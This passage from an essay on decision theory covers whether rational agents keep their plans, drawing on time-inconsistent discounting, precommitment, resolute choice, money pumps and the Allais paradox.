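Suppose that when she reaches E she would do better to switch to some other course of action *t*, so that EU(*t* | E) is greater than EU(*s* | E). Then she could have planned from the start to follow *s* everywhere else and *t* from E onwards. Call this combined plan *s\**. It is identical to *s* until E, so she has the same chance of reaching E, and the same things happen if she doesn't reach it. The two plans therefore differ only in the first term:

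EU(*s\**) − EU(*s*) = P(E) · [EU(*t* | E) − EU(*s* | E)]

Both factors on the right are positive, so *s\** is better than *s*. But *s* was the best plan, so no such *t* exists, and she has no reason to leave her plan at E.

For example, suppose the test has a 0.2 chance of being positive. After a positive result, the patient has a 0.6 chance of recovering with surgery and 0.7 with a drug. After a negative result, he has a 0.9 chance with no treatment. A plan to operate after a positive result gives him an overall chance of recovering of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84, and a plan to use the drug instead gives him 0.86. If Ruth will prefer the drug once she sees a positive result, she already prefers the plan that includes it.

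The proof depends on five assumptions:

1. She uses the same utility function over complete histories at E as at the start.
2. She updates her probabilities by conditionalisation, as she did with the test result.
3. She knew at the start what her options at E would be.
4. What she would do at E makes no difference to her chance of reaching E, or to what happens if she doesn't.
5. Her chance of reaching E is greater than zero.

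The last assumption matters because a best plan can contain a foolish instruction for a situation that she is certain won't arise. The instruction doesn't lower the plan's expected utility when she chooses it, but if the situation does arise, she may have good reason to ignore it. She may also switch between two equally good courses of action, since the proof only rules out switching to a better one.

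The first assumption covers the past as well as the future. If Ruth has promised a patient that she will be at his operation, then on the morning of the operation the histories in which she keeps her promise still differ from those in which she breaks it. If she cared about the promise when she made her plan but later cares only about the hours ahead, her utility function has changed.

### When others predict the later choice

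The fourth assumption fails in a case that *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) takes from Derek Parfit. A driver is stranded in the desert with no money on her. A stranger will take her home if he expects her to pay him a reward when they arrive, and he predicts correctly 99% of the time what she will do. Her utility is 100 if she gets home and keeps her money, 99 if she gets home and pays, and 0 if he leaves her there.

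| | Expected utility in the desert | Utility once she is home |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 | 99 |
| Don't pay | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100 |

In the desert, her best plan is to pay once she is home. When she gets there, she does better by keeping her money, although her utility function hasn't changed and she has learned nothing that her plan didn't account for. The proof fails because changing the last step of her plan from paying to keeping her money also lowers her chance of reaching that step from 0.99 to 0.01. The stranger stops only if he predicts that she will pay, even though nothing she does at home causes him to stop.

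Other philosophers had described people in such cases as "transparent", but disagreed about what that meant. Greene argues that it means only that others can reliably predict what they will do. He compares the driver's position to a version of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, someone may take a closed box alone or take it together with $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if he expected her to take it alone. In Greene's version, the box is open and she can see the million. Similarly, the driver who has reached home already has the benefit of the prediction and must decide whether to give up a little in return.

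The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility at the time of decision. Greene calls this "straightforward maximisation" and proposes "inceptive maximisation" instead, which is to act on the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning. A defender of the usual rule can reply that the ride is over and keeping the money won't undo it. On this view, a driver whom the stranger leaves behind is unlucky to be so predictable, but keeping the money wouldn't have been a mistake. Greene thinks we should judge a theory of rationality by how well its followers can expect to do, given what they believe, and by that standard the usual rule does badly here. Neither side has to suppose that the driver's values change on the way home, because she ranks the three outcomes the same way throughout.

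### Discounting by distance from now

The whisky drinker's plan failed instead because the value he placed on drinking changed. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed how an ordinary preference for having things sooner can cause such a change. He concluded that someone who plans her spending to suit herself today generally won't follow the plan later, even if everything turns out as she expected.

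Strotz's consumer evaluates a plan by adding up the satisfaction it gives her at each date, after multiplying each amount by a weight. Judged on day τ, the plan is worth

Σ λ(*t* − τ) · *u*(*c*ₜ, *t*)

where *c*ₜ is what she consumes on day *t*, *u* is the satisfaction she gets from it, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away day *t* is. Satisfaction today has a weight of 1. Strotz was careful to separate distance from date. He might give special weight to drinking champagne next 26 September because that day is a certain number of months away, or because it is his birthday. The first kind of weight changes as the day approaches, but the second doesn't.

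Suppose an agent can have 10 units of satisfaction on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. If she multiplies everything later than today by 0.6, she plans to wait but changes her mind on day 10. If she instead multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay, she plans to wait and does so.

| | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything later than today × 0.6, judged on day 0 | 6 | 9 | wait |
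| The same rule, judged on day 10 | 10 | 9 | take the 10 |
| 0.9 for each day of delay, judged on day 0 | 3.49 | 4.71 | wait |
| The same rule, judged on day 10 | 10 | 13.5 | wait |

Economists call the first agent present-biased and the second agent's discounting exponential or geometric. By day 10, both options are worth about 2.87 times as much to the second agent as they were on day 0, so her preferences are the same. For the first agent, the value of the 10 has risen from 6 to 10, while the value of the 15 has stayed at 9.

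Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting by distance that always avoids such reversals. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) states the condition in terms of ratios. The weight of day 11 relative to day 10 is λ(11)/λ(10) when judged on day 0 and λ(1)/λ(0) when judged on day 10. If these ratios differ, some pair of rewards will make her change her mind. The same is true for any other pair of days and any date from which she judges them, so to avoid reversals, each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number *k*. The weight of something *n* days away is therefore *k*ⁿ.

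Many people's preferences seem to violate this condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, psychologists have found many cases in which people and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller one when it is close. A common formula for such preferences is hyperbolic discounting, which *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) illustrates with the weight 1/(1 + *n*). If *n* is the delay in days, the options in the example above are worth 0.91 and 1.25 on day 0, so the agent plans to wait. They are worth 5 each on day 9, and 10 and 7.5 on day 10, so she takes the 10.

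A consistent agent can still be impatient. An agent with a daily factor of 0.6 prefers 10 on day 10 to 15 on day 11 whenever we ask her. She never breaks a plan to wait because she never makes one, but she ends up with less than an inconsistent agent who can sometimes wait. Rationality alone doesn't require exponential discounting either. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, chose it because it was easy to work with and stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Strotz's result gives an agent a reason to use it if she discounts by distance and wants to keep her plans, but it doesn't determine which *k* she should use, or whether she should discount at all.

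On both days, the present-biased agent used the same formula to add up the weighted satisfactions and chose the option with the larger total. But she ranked the history in which she gets 10 on day 10 below its rival on day 0 and above it on day 10, although she had learned nothing in between. By the test of ranking complete outcomes, her values have changed. Strotz says that each day such a consumer is "a different person with a new discount function". The agent's rule is always "now counts in full and later counts 0.6", but "now" refers to a different day each time she applies it, so the rule gives her a new utility function each day. Someone writing down an agent's values should therefore replace every "now" with a date and check whether the agent still accepts the result.

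### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences that are easy to confuse. Preferences are *stationary* if, on a given day, delaying two dated rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent chooses. They are *time invariant* if she makes the same choice every day between rewards with the same delays from that day. They are *time consistent* if her ranking of two rewards with fixed dates doesn't change as time passes.

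Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent has stationary and time-invariant preferences, and on day 0 she prefers receiving 15 on day 11 to receiving 10 on day 10. By stationarity, she also prefers 15 on day 1 to 10 on day 0. By time invariance, when day 10 comes, she will prefer 15 the next day to 10 that day. This is the same preference she had on day 0, so she hasn't changed her mind. The other two cases are similar.

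| How the agent discounts | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for each day of delay | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 for anything later than today | no | yes | no |
| 0.9 for each day of delay until day 9, and 0.6 from day 10 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 for anything later than day 0, whatever day it is now | no | no | yes |

The agent in the third row always discounts exponentially, but she becomes less patient on day 10. She plans to wait for the 15, but on day 10 it is worth only 9 to her. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents like this, and gives the example of a young person who knows from watching older people that her own discounting will change in middle age.

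The agent in the last row discounts from a fixed calendar date. On day 0, like the present-biased agent, she would rather have 10 at once than 15 the next day. But on day 0 and every day after it, she values 10 on day 10 at 6 and 15 on day 11 at 9, so she waits for the 15. Strotz's result doesn't rule out her way of discounting, because her weights depend on the date and not on its distance from now. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies a more general model, in which an agent may use a different discount function at each age, and characterises which of these functions are consistent. As with any utility function, the weights at a later age may all be multiplied by the same positive factor, but their proportions must stay the same.

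Distrust can give an agent a good reason to choose as if day 0 were special for ever, which may otherwise seem arbitrary. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the person promising her future rewards is honest. If he is dishonest, she will get nothing after today. On day 0, the 10 on day 10 has an expected value of 6, and the 15 on day 11 has an expected value of 9. If he turns up on day 10 with the 10, she learns that he is honest and is happy to wait for the 15. Her answers on day 0 are the same as the present-biased agent's, but she keeps her plan, as the consistency result implies. We therefore can't identify present bias from one day's answers.

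Halevy tested this with first-year students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between $100 and various amounts paid a week later. On the first day, they chose between payments that day and a week later, and between payments in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the earlier payment now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, including 15 whose preferences were neither stationary nor time invariant. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, so one could not have predicted from their first-day choices that they would change their minds. Only three students showed the textbook pattern, in which the same present bias appears on both days and accounts for the change.

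Some of the students may have been short of cash. Twenty-five of them took every immediate payment on at least one of the lists, and only four of these had time-invariant preferences. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for satisfaction, because a student who receives $100 today can spend it next month. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were consistent about money but not about when to do unpleasant work. He suspects that the design caused the difference. Halevy's own results are therefore more useful for learning how to identify present bias than for estimating how many people have it when they are tempted by something like a drink.

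Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* shows that time invariance requires more than unchanging tastes. Suppose someone likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want it every day. She had none yesterday and won't have any tomorrow, so she would like some today. She will have a glass in nine days, so she would rather not have one the day after that, on day 10, and when day 10 comes she still won't want one. Her preferences are consistent, but they aren't stationary, and they violate time invariance even though her tastes haven't changed. The puzzle disappears if we describe the whole sequence of days, including past ones, because she always prefers to have wine on a day when she has none the day before or the day after.

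### Caring about future well-being

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, show that present bias can come from more concern for the future than standard models allow, even though it looks like a lack of concern for one's future self. They imagine someone who has won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks' time. Her well-being next week will already depend on the trip, because she will care about her future then as she does now. If she cares now about her well-being next week, she should take this into account.

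Consider an agent with three days left, who gets satisfaction *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ on those days. On each day her well-being is that day's satisfaction, plus 0.6 of the next day's well-being and 0.24 of the well-being of the day after. On day 3 it is *u*₃, and on day 2 it is *u*₂ + 0.6*u*₃. On day 1 it is

*u*₁ + 0.6(*u*₂ + 0.6*u*₃) + 0.24*u*₃ = *u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ + 0.6*u*₃

On day 1, she therefore values 10 on day 2 at 6, and 15 on day 3 at 9. On day 2, she values them at 10 and 9, so her preference reverses, as the present-biased agent's does, although her attitude to future well-being never changes. If we remove the 0.24, so that she cares directly only about the next day's well-being, her weights become 1, 0.6 and 0.36, which is exponential discounting, and she is consistent again.

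Galperti and Strulovici prove that this holds generally. In their model, an agent is time consistent if and only if she directly cares about her own well-being no further ahead than the next period. A reversal may therefore reflect something she cares about, and training herself out of it could mean caring less about some of her future days.

### Hammond's potential addict

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, uses an example from Peter Hammond to explain what an agent can do when she can't rely on her later preferences. A man is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to try it and stop while it is still harmless, but he would rather abstain than become an addict. Once he has tried it, he will be hooked and will prefer addiction to stopping.

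| | First choice | Second choice | Outcome by his original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive chooser | tries the drug | carries on | worst |
| Sophisticated chooser | abstains | none | second best |
| Resolute chooser | tries the drug | stops | best |

The naive chooser follows the plan he now likes best without predicting his later preferences. He starts taking the drug, sincerely intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated chooser works backwards from his later choice. He sees that he would carry on if he started, which leaves only abstaining or addiction, so he abstains because he prefers it. The resolute chooser, whom Edward McClennen described in 1990, tries the drug and then stops because that was his plan, even though by then he would prefer to carry on.

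The sophisticated chooser treats his later choices as facts about the world, much as he would treat another person's choices. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning. Later economists describe it as a game between a person's present and future selves, and look for a plan that no self would want to abandon when its turn came. Lattimore and Hutter show that a rational policy of this sort exists for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent.

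Foresight can leave such an agent worse off. Suppose the agent who multiplies anything later than today by 0.6 can take a reward of 10 on day 1, 15 on day 2 or 23 on day 3. If she is naive, she plans on day 1 to wait for the 23, which is worth 13.8 to her. On day 2 she takes the 15 instead, because the 23 is still worth 13.8. If she is sophisticated, she knows on day 1 that she would take the 15 on day 2. The 15 is worth 9 to her now, so she takes the 10. A resolute agent waits as planned and gets the 23.

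In other cases, naive and sophisticated choosers behave identically, and an unchanging utility function would also fit their behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which this happens. A simple case is someone with $220 to spend over three days, whose satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what she spends, and who multiplies the satisfaction of each later day by 0.6. On day 1 she spends $100, and if she is naive she plans to spend $60 on each of the other days. On day 2 she divides the remaining $120 in the ratio 1 : 0.6, spending $75 and leaving $45. A sophisticated spender foresees this but still spends $100 on day 1, because she gives the other two days a total weight of 1.2 however she will divide the money between them. Someone who gave the three days fixed weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.45 would also spend $100, $75 and $45.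 We could identify the naive spender only by asking her on day 1 what she planned to do.

### Precommitment

An agent who foresees a reversal can also try to prevent it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asked them to let him go. Hammond's potential addict might give his supply of the drug to a friend, who will let him have one dose and destroy the rest. He then gets the outcome he originally wanted most without having to resist taking more.

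The agent choosing between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11 values these at 6 and 9 on day 0, but she knows that she will take the 10 if she is free to. She would therefore give up as much as 3 units of satisfaction on day 0 to commit herself to waiting. On day 10 she will regret this commitment, since the 10 will then be worth more to her than the 15. Strotz regarded such regret as normal, because an agent who would never feel it wouldn't need to bind herself.

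Strotz thought that people commit themselves in advance all the time. They buy insurance policies and join savings clubs that pay poor returns, and he had his own nine-month salary spread over twelve months, giving up interest he could have used. He was puzzled that people don't do it more. Halevy cites a study in which 11% of people took up a savings account designed to help them stop smoking, and another in which 35% accepted a pay scheme that committed them to a target.

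Strotz's explanation was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose there is some chance of an emergency on day 10 that would make the 10 worth 30 to the agent. Valued on day 0, binding herself to wait is worth 9 whether or not there is an emergency, while staying free is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 in an emergency and 6 otherwise. Staying free is therefore better if the chance of an emergency is more than 1/4.

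A penalty can be better than either. If she loses 2 units by taking the 10, she will wait on an ordinary day, because 8 is less than 9. In an emergency she will accept the penalty and still get 28. With a 1/4 chance of an emergency, the penalty arrangement is worth 0.25 × 0.6 × 28 + 0.75 × 9 = 10.95 on day 0, compared with 9 for each of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pension scheme that works like this, taking contributions automatically from someone's pay and charging a penalty for early withdrawals.

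### Which day's valuation to write down

Precommitment gives one day's valuation power over another's, and it isn't obvious which should take priority. Strotz thought that the usual idea of respecting a consumer's own choices loses its meaning here, because a person over time is like a family in which a different brother controls the money each year. He still suggested trusting a person's judgement about how to divide things between future dates, as long as none of the dates is close. For the agent in our example, this means asking on day 0 about days 10 and 11 and writing down that she prefers the 15.

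This is sensible advice for someone who regards her own impatience as a weakness. But someone choosing in advance isn't yet giving anything up, and may underestimate how hard waiting will be. Galperti and Strulovici offer a different reason for caution. In their model, a present-biased agent takes account of her well-being at every later date when she chooses, whereas an exponential discounter takes account only of her well-being at the next date. They suggest that the present-biased agent's choices may therefore be a better guide to her welfare.

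Strotz also asked what happens when people learn to be consistent. He supposed that most of us start out present-biased, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan as if we discounted at a constant rate. In some people the training changes their tastes, and they stop being present-biased. Others keep their old tastes but learn to act against them, with occasional binges and sprees. The first group's values have changed, which is the kind of change Kruel worried about, while the second group have only learned a policy. One way to tell them apart is to offer them an easy way to bind themselves, since only the second group have any use for it.

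### Is it rational to be resolute?

Resolute choice seems to give an agent the benefits of precommitment without the expense. Hammond's resolute chooser does better than the other two by his original ranking, and he doesn't have to pay a friend to guard the drug. The philosophers David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have also argued that having adopted a plan can make it rational to act against one's present preferences.

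It is hard to explain why he should stop when the time comes. If he prefers carrying on, all things considered, stopping gives him less of what he now wants. If he values keeping his resolutions so much that he prefers to stop, his preferences haven't reversed, and he needs no special theory of rationality. In recent work, Bratman has moved towards the second description. He suggests that a plan may put rational pressure on an agent to change his present preferences, instead of requiring him to act against them.

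Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle sharpens the disagreement. A billionaire will pay a man a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He doesn't have to drink it to keep the money, so by the afternoon he has no reason to. But if he knows this at midnight, he can hardly intend to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen say it is rational for him to form the plan and then drink the toxin, because people who reason this way get the million. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd, including some who would praise a dieter for refusing a second helping.

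Bratman's explanation of why we should resist temptation depends on regret. Other things being equal, a planner should stick to a plan if she would later regret abandoning it. This gives the agent choosing between 10 and 15 a reason to wait, because if she takes the 10, she will wish on day 11 that she had waited. It gives the addict a reason to stop only if he will eventually wish he had, and Hammond's description allows that he may never regret carrying on.

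Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires resolutions. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent her from finishing, but too many seconds will. She has to stop in time, but not at a moment fixed beforehand, and she can do so by remembering that she wants to finish the memo. This account works well for the memo, but Hammond's potential addict has only one chance to stop, so he can't delay and still succeed.

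The case for resoluteness is strongest when the later self also gains from it. The driver who pays when she gets home is better off, by her values at that moment, than if the stranger had left her in the desert. The agent who could have had 10, 15 or 23 is in a similar position, except that she predicts her own choices. On day 2, she would rather take the 15 than wait for the 23. But if she were disposed to take it, she would have foreseen this on day 1 and settled for the 10. Waiting for the 23 is better than getting the 10 even by her valuation on day 2, so she can see an advantage in being resolute even when it is hardest.

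The agent choosing between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11 has no such reason. If she isn't resolute, she takes the 10, which is what she wants on day 10, and if she is, she waits for the 15, which she values at only 9 on day 10. Being resolute is therefore better by her day 0 valuation and worse by her day 10 valuation. The greater success of resolute people doesn't settle what she should do unless someone first shows that her day 0 valuation is the right measure of success.

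## Preferences that no utility function fits

An agent whose valuation changes over time has at least one utility function for each day, but some people's preferences don't fit any utility function even at a single moment. If these people adopt expected-utility maximisation, they have to change what they prefer.

### A circle of preferences

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for onions would have to be both higher and lower than the number for mushrooms. Suppose she is about to get a slice with mushrooms. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onions and from onions to mushrooms. She is back to mushrooms and has a penny less. Philosophers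 call a series of trades like this a money pump.

Such circles can have ordinary causes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can tell one lump from three, and because she has a sweet tooth, she prefers three to one.

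The diner could escape the first pump by thinking ahead. She knows that if she swaps pineapple for onions, she will then swap the onions for mushrooms. She likes pineapple better than mushrooms, so she stops at pineapple, having paid a penny for a slice she prefers to the one she started with.

Gustafsson therefore considers pumps in which the payment comes first. Suppose she has a slice with onions, and for a penny the waiter will leave her alone. If she doesn't pay, he will offer her pineapple in exchange, and if she refuses that, he will offer her mushrooms. She would accept the mushrooms, since she prefers them to onions. Refusing the pineapple would get her mushrooms, so she would accept the pineapple, which she prefers to mushrooms. But she prefers onions to pineapple, even at the cost of a penny, so she pays the waiter to go away. Here she pays because she thinks ahead, even though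 she could have kept her onions for nothing by refusing every offer.

### Reasons to break the circle

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that any of the six strict orderings of the toppings would stop the pump. But it is unclear whether the diner has a reason of her own to adopt one. She prefers keeping the penny to losing it, but she also preferred what she got at every swap to what she gave away. According to the argument, she should keep her preference about the penny and revise her preferences about toppings. She could instead judge her trades by the toppings, in which case each one was an improvement.

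Becoming consistent can look like a loss to her beforehand. Suppose she makes her preferences consistent by coming to prefer onions to mushrooms. She will then pay a penny to swap mushrooms for onions, a slice she currently likes less. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes this point about an AI system with circular preferences that is designing its successor. If the successor's preferences are transitive, it may spend resources on things its designer likes less.

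The diner's reason to be consistent is only as strong as her interest in a penny, but the same kind of reason is stronger when more is at stake. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator called Robert cares about children's lives and old people's lives. In one department he moves money to save two children instead of eight old people. In another he twice gives up the chance to save one child in order to save two old people. Overall, he has saved as many children as if he had made the opposite choices, and four fewer old people. Robert approved of each decision for the sake of the lives it would save, and he can see that he could have saved more. Whether he decides that a child's life is worth three old people's lives or five, his reason for using that rate consistently comes from his concern for his patients.

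How much an agent gains from consistency also depends on the situations she is likely to face. Bales observes that a money pump harms her only if someone knows her preferences, wants to exploit them, and is in a position to offer the trades. Fraudsters usually rely on false information instead, and transitive preferences don't protect against that. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* suggests that most people avoid money pumps by ignoring clever-looking bets. Bales adds that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet the companies seem to survive. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

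Circular preferences can cause losses even when nobody exploits them. Steve Omohundro, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagines someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis from each city to the one they prefer.

An agent can break a circle of preferences without losing anything she values for its own sake. The coffee drinker wants her coffee to taste good and wants to eat less sugar. She may conclude that each lump improves the taste a little even when she can't notice it, and then decide how much improvement justifies a lump. She gives up one of her three preferences between cups, but she still cares about taste and sugar. But if the diner prefers mushrooms to onions for no further reason, she loses something she wanted when she gives up that preference.

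### The Allais case

The best-known challenge to expected utility theory comes from Maurice Allais, who presented it in 1953. It doesn't involve a circle. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets and two separate choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
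| Second choice: 11% chance | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, for reasons that sound sensible. In the first choice, they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could be sure of a fortune. In the second, they will probably get nothing anyway, and a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance.

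No utility function can produce both choices. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. If the certain million has the higher expected utility, then

*u*($1m) > 0.89 · *u*($1m) + 0.10 · *u*($5m)

and subtracting 0.89 · *u*($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 · *u*($1m) > 0.10 · *u*($5m).

But if the 10% chance of $5 million is better than the 11% chance of $1 million, then

0.10 · *u*($5m) > 0.11 · *u*($1m).

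If a million dollars has a utility of 1, the utility of five million would have to be both below and above 1.1. This contradiction holds for every utility function over money, so it can't be resolved by saying that the extra four million is worth less to someone who already has a million.

These choices violate the independence axiom. On tickets 1–89, both options in the first choice pay $1 million and both options in the second pay nothing, so these tickets shouldn't affect either decision. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets. Anyone whose preferences satisfy independence therefore takes the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

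As with Maurice and his mountain, one can try to remove the conflict by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than simply getting nothing. But in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) gives the example of Frieda, who cares only about how much money she ends up with and still makes the usual choices.

Suppose Frieda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.25 for $5 million. She values an option by adding a fifth of the utility of its worst possible outcome to four fifths of its expected utility:

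| | Worst outcome | Expected utility | Value to Frieda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble in the first choice | 0 | 1.015 | 0.812 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0 | 0.11 | 0.088 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

Her rule produces the usual pair of choices and never leads her to prefer an option that pays less on every ticket. She assigns a number to each outcome, so a utility function fits her preferences between outcomes, but her preferences between gambles don't fit the expected value of any utility function.

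Daniel Ellsberg described a similar conflict in which the odds are unknown. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. They would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities can represent both. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

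### Choosing after part of the draw

The Allais preferences cause trouble for Frieda's plans if she learns something about the draw before she chooses. Suppose that in the second choice she first finds out whether the ticket is one of 1–89. If it is, she gets nothing. If it isn't (probability 0.11), she can take either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.1 to her. Planning to take the $1 million gives her an 11% chance of getting it, worth 0.088, so she plans to gamble. If the draw then lets her choose, the certain million is worth 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 10/11 × 1.25, or about 1.14, but because its worst outcome is 0, it is worth only 0.91 to her. She therefore takes the million, abandoning a plan she made for exactly this situation.

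The present-biased agent abandoned her plan because she had come to rank the outcomes differently. Frieda's utilities for the outcomes stay the same, but she changes course because she values an option more when its outcome is certain. Before the draw, even a plan to take the million leaves an 89% chance of nothing. Once she knows that the ticket isn't one of 1–89, taking the million is certain to pay out, so she values it more. The proof that an expected-utility maximiser keeps her plans doesn't apply to Frieda, because she doesn't value a plan by averaging its value if she gets to choose with its value if she doesn't.

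Someone with the Allais preferences might prefer the 10/11 chance of $5 million to a certain million. She would then carry out her plan in the second choice but abandon it in the first, where she would plan on the certain million and then gamble once she learned that the ticket was one of the last eleven. Thoma explains that anyone who treats the same remaining options in the same way must depart from the Allais preferences in one of the two choices.

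Frieda may also pay to restrict her own later choice. Suppose that before the draw she can commit herself to gambling, for a fee that lowers her utility by 0.01 whatever happens. She knows that without the commitment she would take the million, so staying free is worth 0.088 to her. Committing herself is worth 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so she pays. If she had kept the fee and gambled anyway, she would have been richer on every ticket.

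### The argument for independence

Peter Hammond used cases like this to argue that rational agents satisfy independence. As Thoma reconstructs the argument, Hammond requires an agent to be a sophisticated chooser and to end up with the plan she would have chosen if she had settled everything at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected-utility maximiser can always do both. Frieda is sophisticated, but she ends up with an 11% chance of $1 million, although at the start she would have chosen the 10% chance of $5 million. Edward McClennen rejected the argument. He thought Frieda could be resolute instead of sophisticated, and gamble because that was her plan.

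Gustafsson's version relies on the fee. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A rational agent predicts her own later choices and takes them into account.
2. Whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on what she can still get, and not on what she could have had earlier.
3. If she prefers one gamble to another, there is some fee small enough that she would pay it to get the one she prefers.
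4. It is irrational to pay for something she could have kept for free, if she knows in advance what choices she will face.
5. Someone with her preferences could face this series of choices.
6. If her preferences would lead her into such a payment although she was otherwise rational, the preferences are irrational.

Frieda foresees that she will take the million, because by then only the remaining options matter. She therefore pays to commit herself to the gamble, even though she could have had it for free. She has made no other mistake, so her preferences must be irrational.

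This pump depends on her preferring the certain million to the 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson gives another that works on anyone with the two Allais preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides which choice she faces. On heads, she holds the first gamble in the table and can pay a small fee to swap it for the certain million. On tails, she holds the 11% chance of $1 million and can pay to swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million. She would pay in both cases. But counting the coin and the tickets together, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not she swaps. Before the toss she can see that she would be paying for no improvement, so she would pay a slightly smaller fee to avoid the offers. She could have avoided both fees by refusing to swap.

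Independence also gives some protection against such losses. *Money pumping*, a forum post, sketches a proof that nobody can be sure of extracting money this way from an agent who satisfies independence. Each time she trades one gamble for another she prefers, at least one result of the draw leaves her better off than if she had kept the first gamble. So no series of trades she is glad to make is guaranteed to bring her back to where she started.

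The argument works best for people who care about things like money. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz doubts that it supports a rule for everyone, whatever they want. If Ruth's outcomes include how she came to have something, "getting the money honestly" can't be a prize in a lottery that she enters by lying. She may have no preferences about such impossible lotteries, which would violate the axioms but never lose her anything. A money pump also requires the same outcome to appear at several points, which may be impossible if outcomes include facts about which choices led to them.

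Schwarz suggests a repair that starts with an agent who cares only about getting as much money as possible. We could show that she will suffer avoidable losses unless she ranks gambles by expected utility. If there is one correct rule for turning beliefs and desires into choices, it must agree with expected utility in her case, and the expected-utility rule is plausibly the simplest that does. He presents this as an inference to the best explanation, with many details still to fill in. The argument also assumes that a single rule covers everyone, which someone will reject if they think Ruth's concern for honesty calls for a different way of choosing.

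### Attitudes to risk as means or ends

Defenders of expected utility theory often present it as a theory about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality that leaves open which desires are appropriate. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, contrasts two interpretations of the theory. David Gauthier holds that it expresses the idea that reason only serves an agent's ends. Leonard Savage suggests that it describes the form of good reasoning and isn't instrumental.

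The Allais case is a problem for each interpretation. If reason only serves an agent's ends, the theory should accept whatever she wants, and some people seem to want certainty itself. Independence rules out the resulting preferences, unless we can count certainty as part of the outcomes. In that sense the axiom restricts her ends as well as her means. If the theory describes only the form of good reasoning, it may restrict her ends, but she can ask why she should accept a form that excludes something she wants. *Rationality in Economics* similarly objects that rationality has become little more than a very demanding test of structural consistency.

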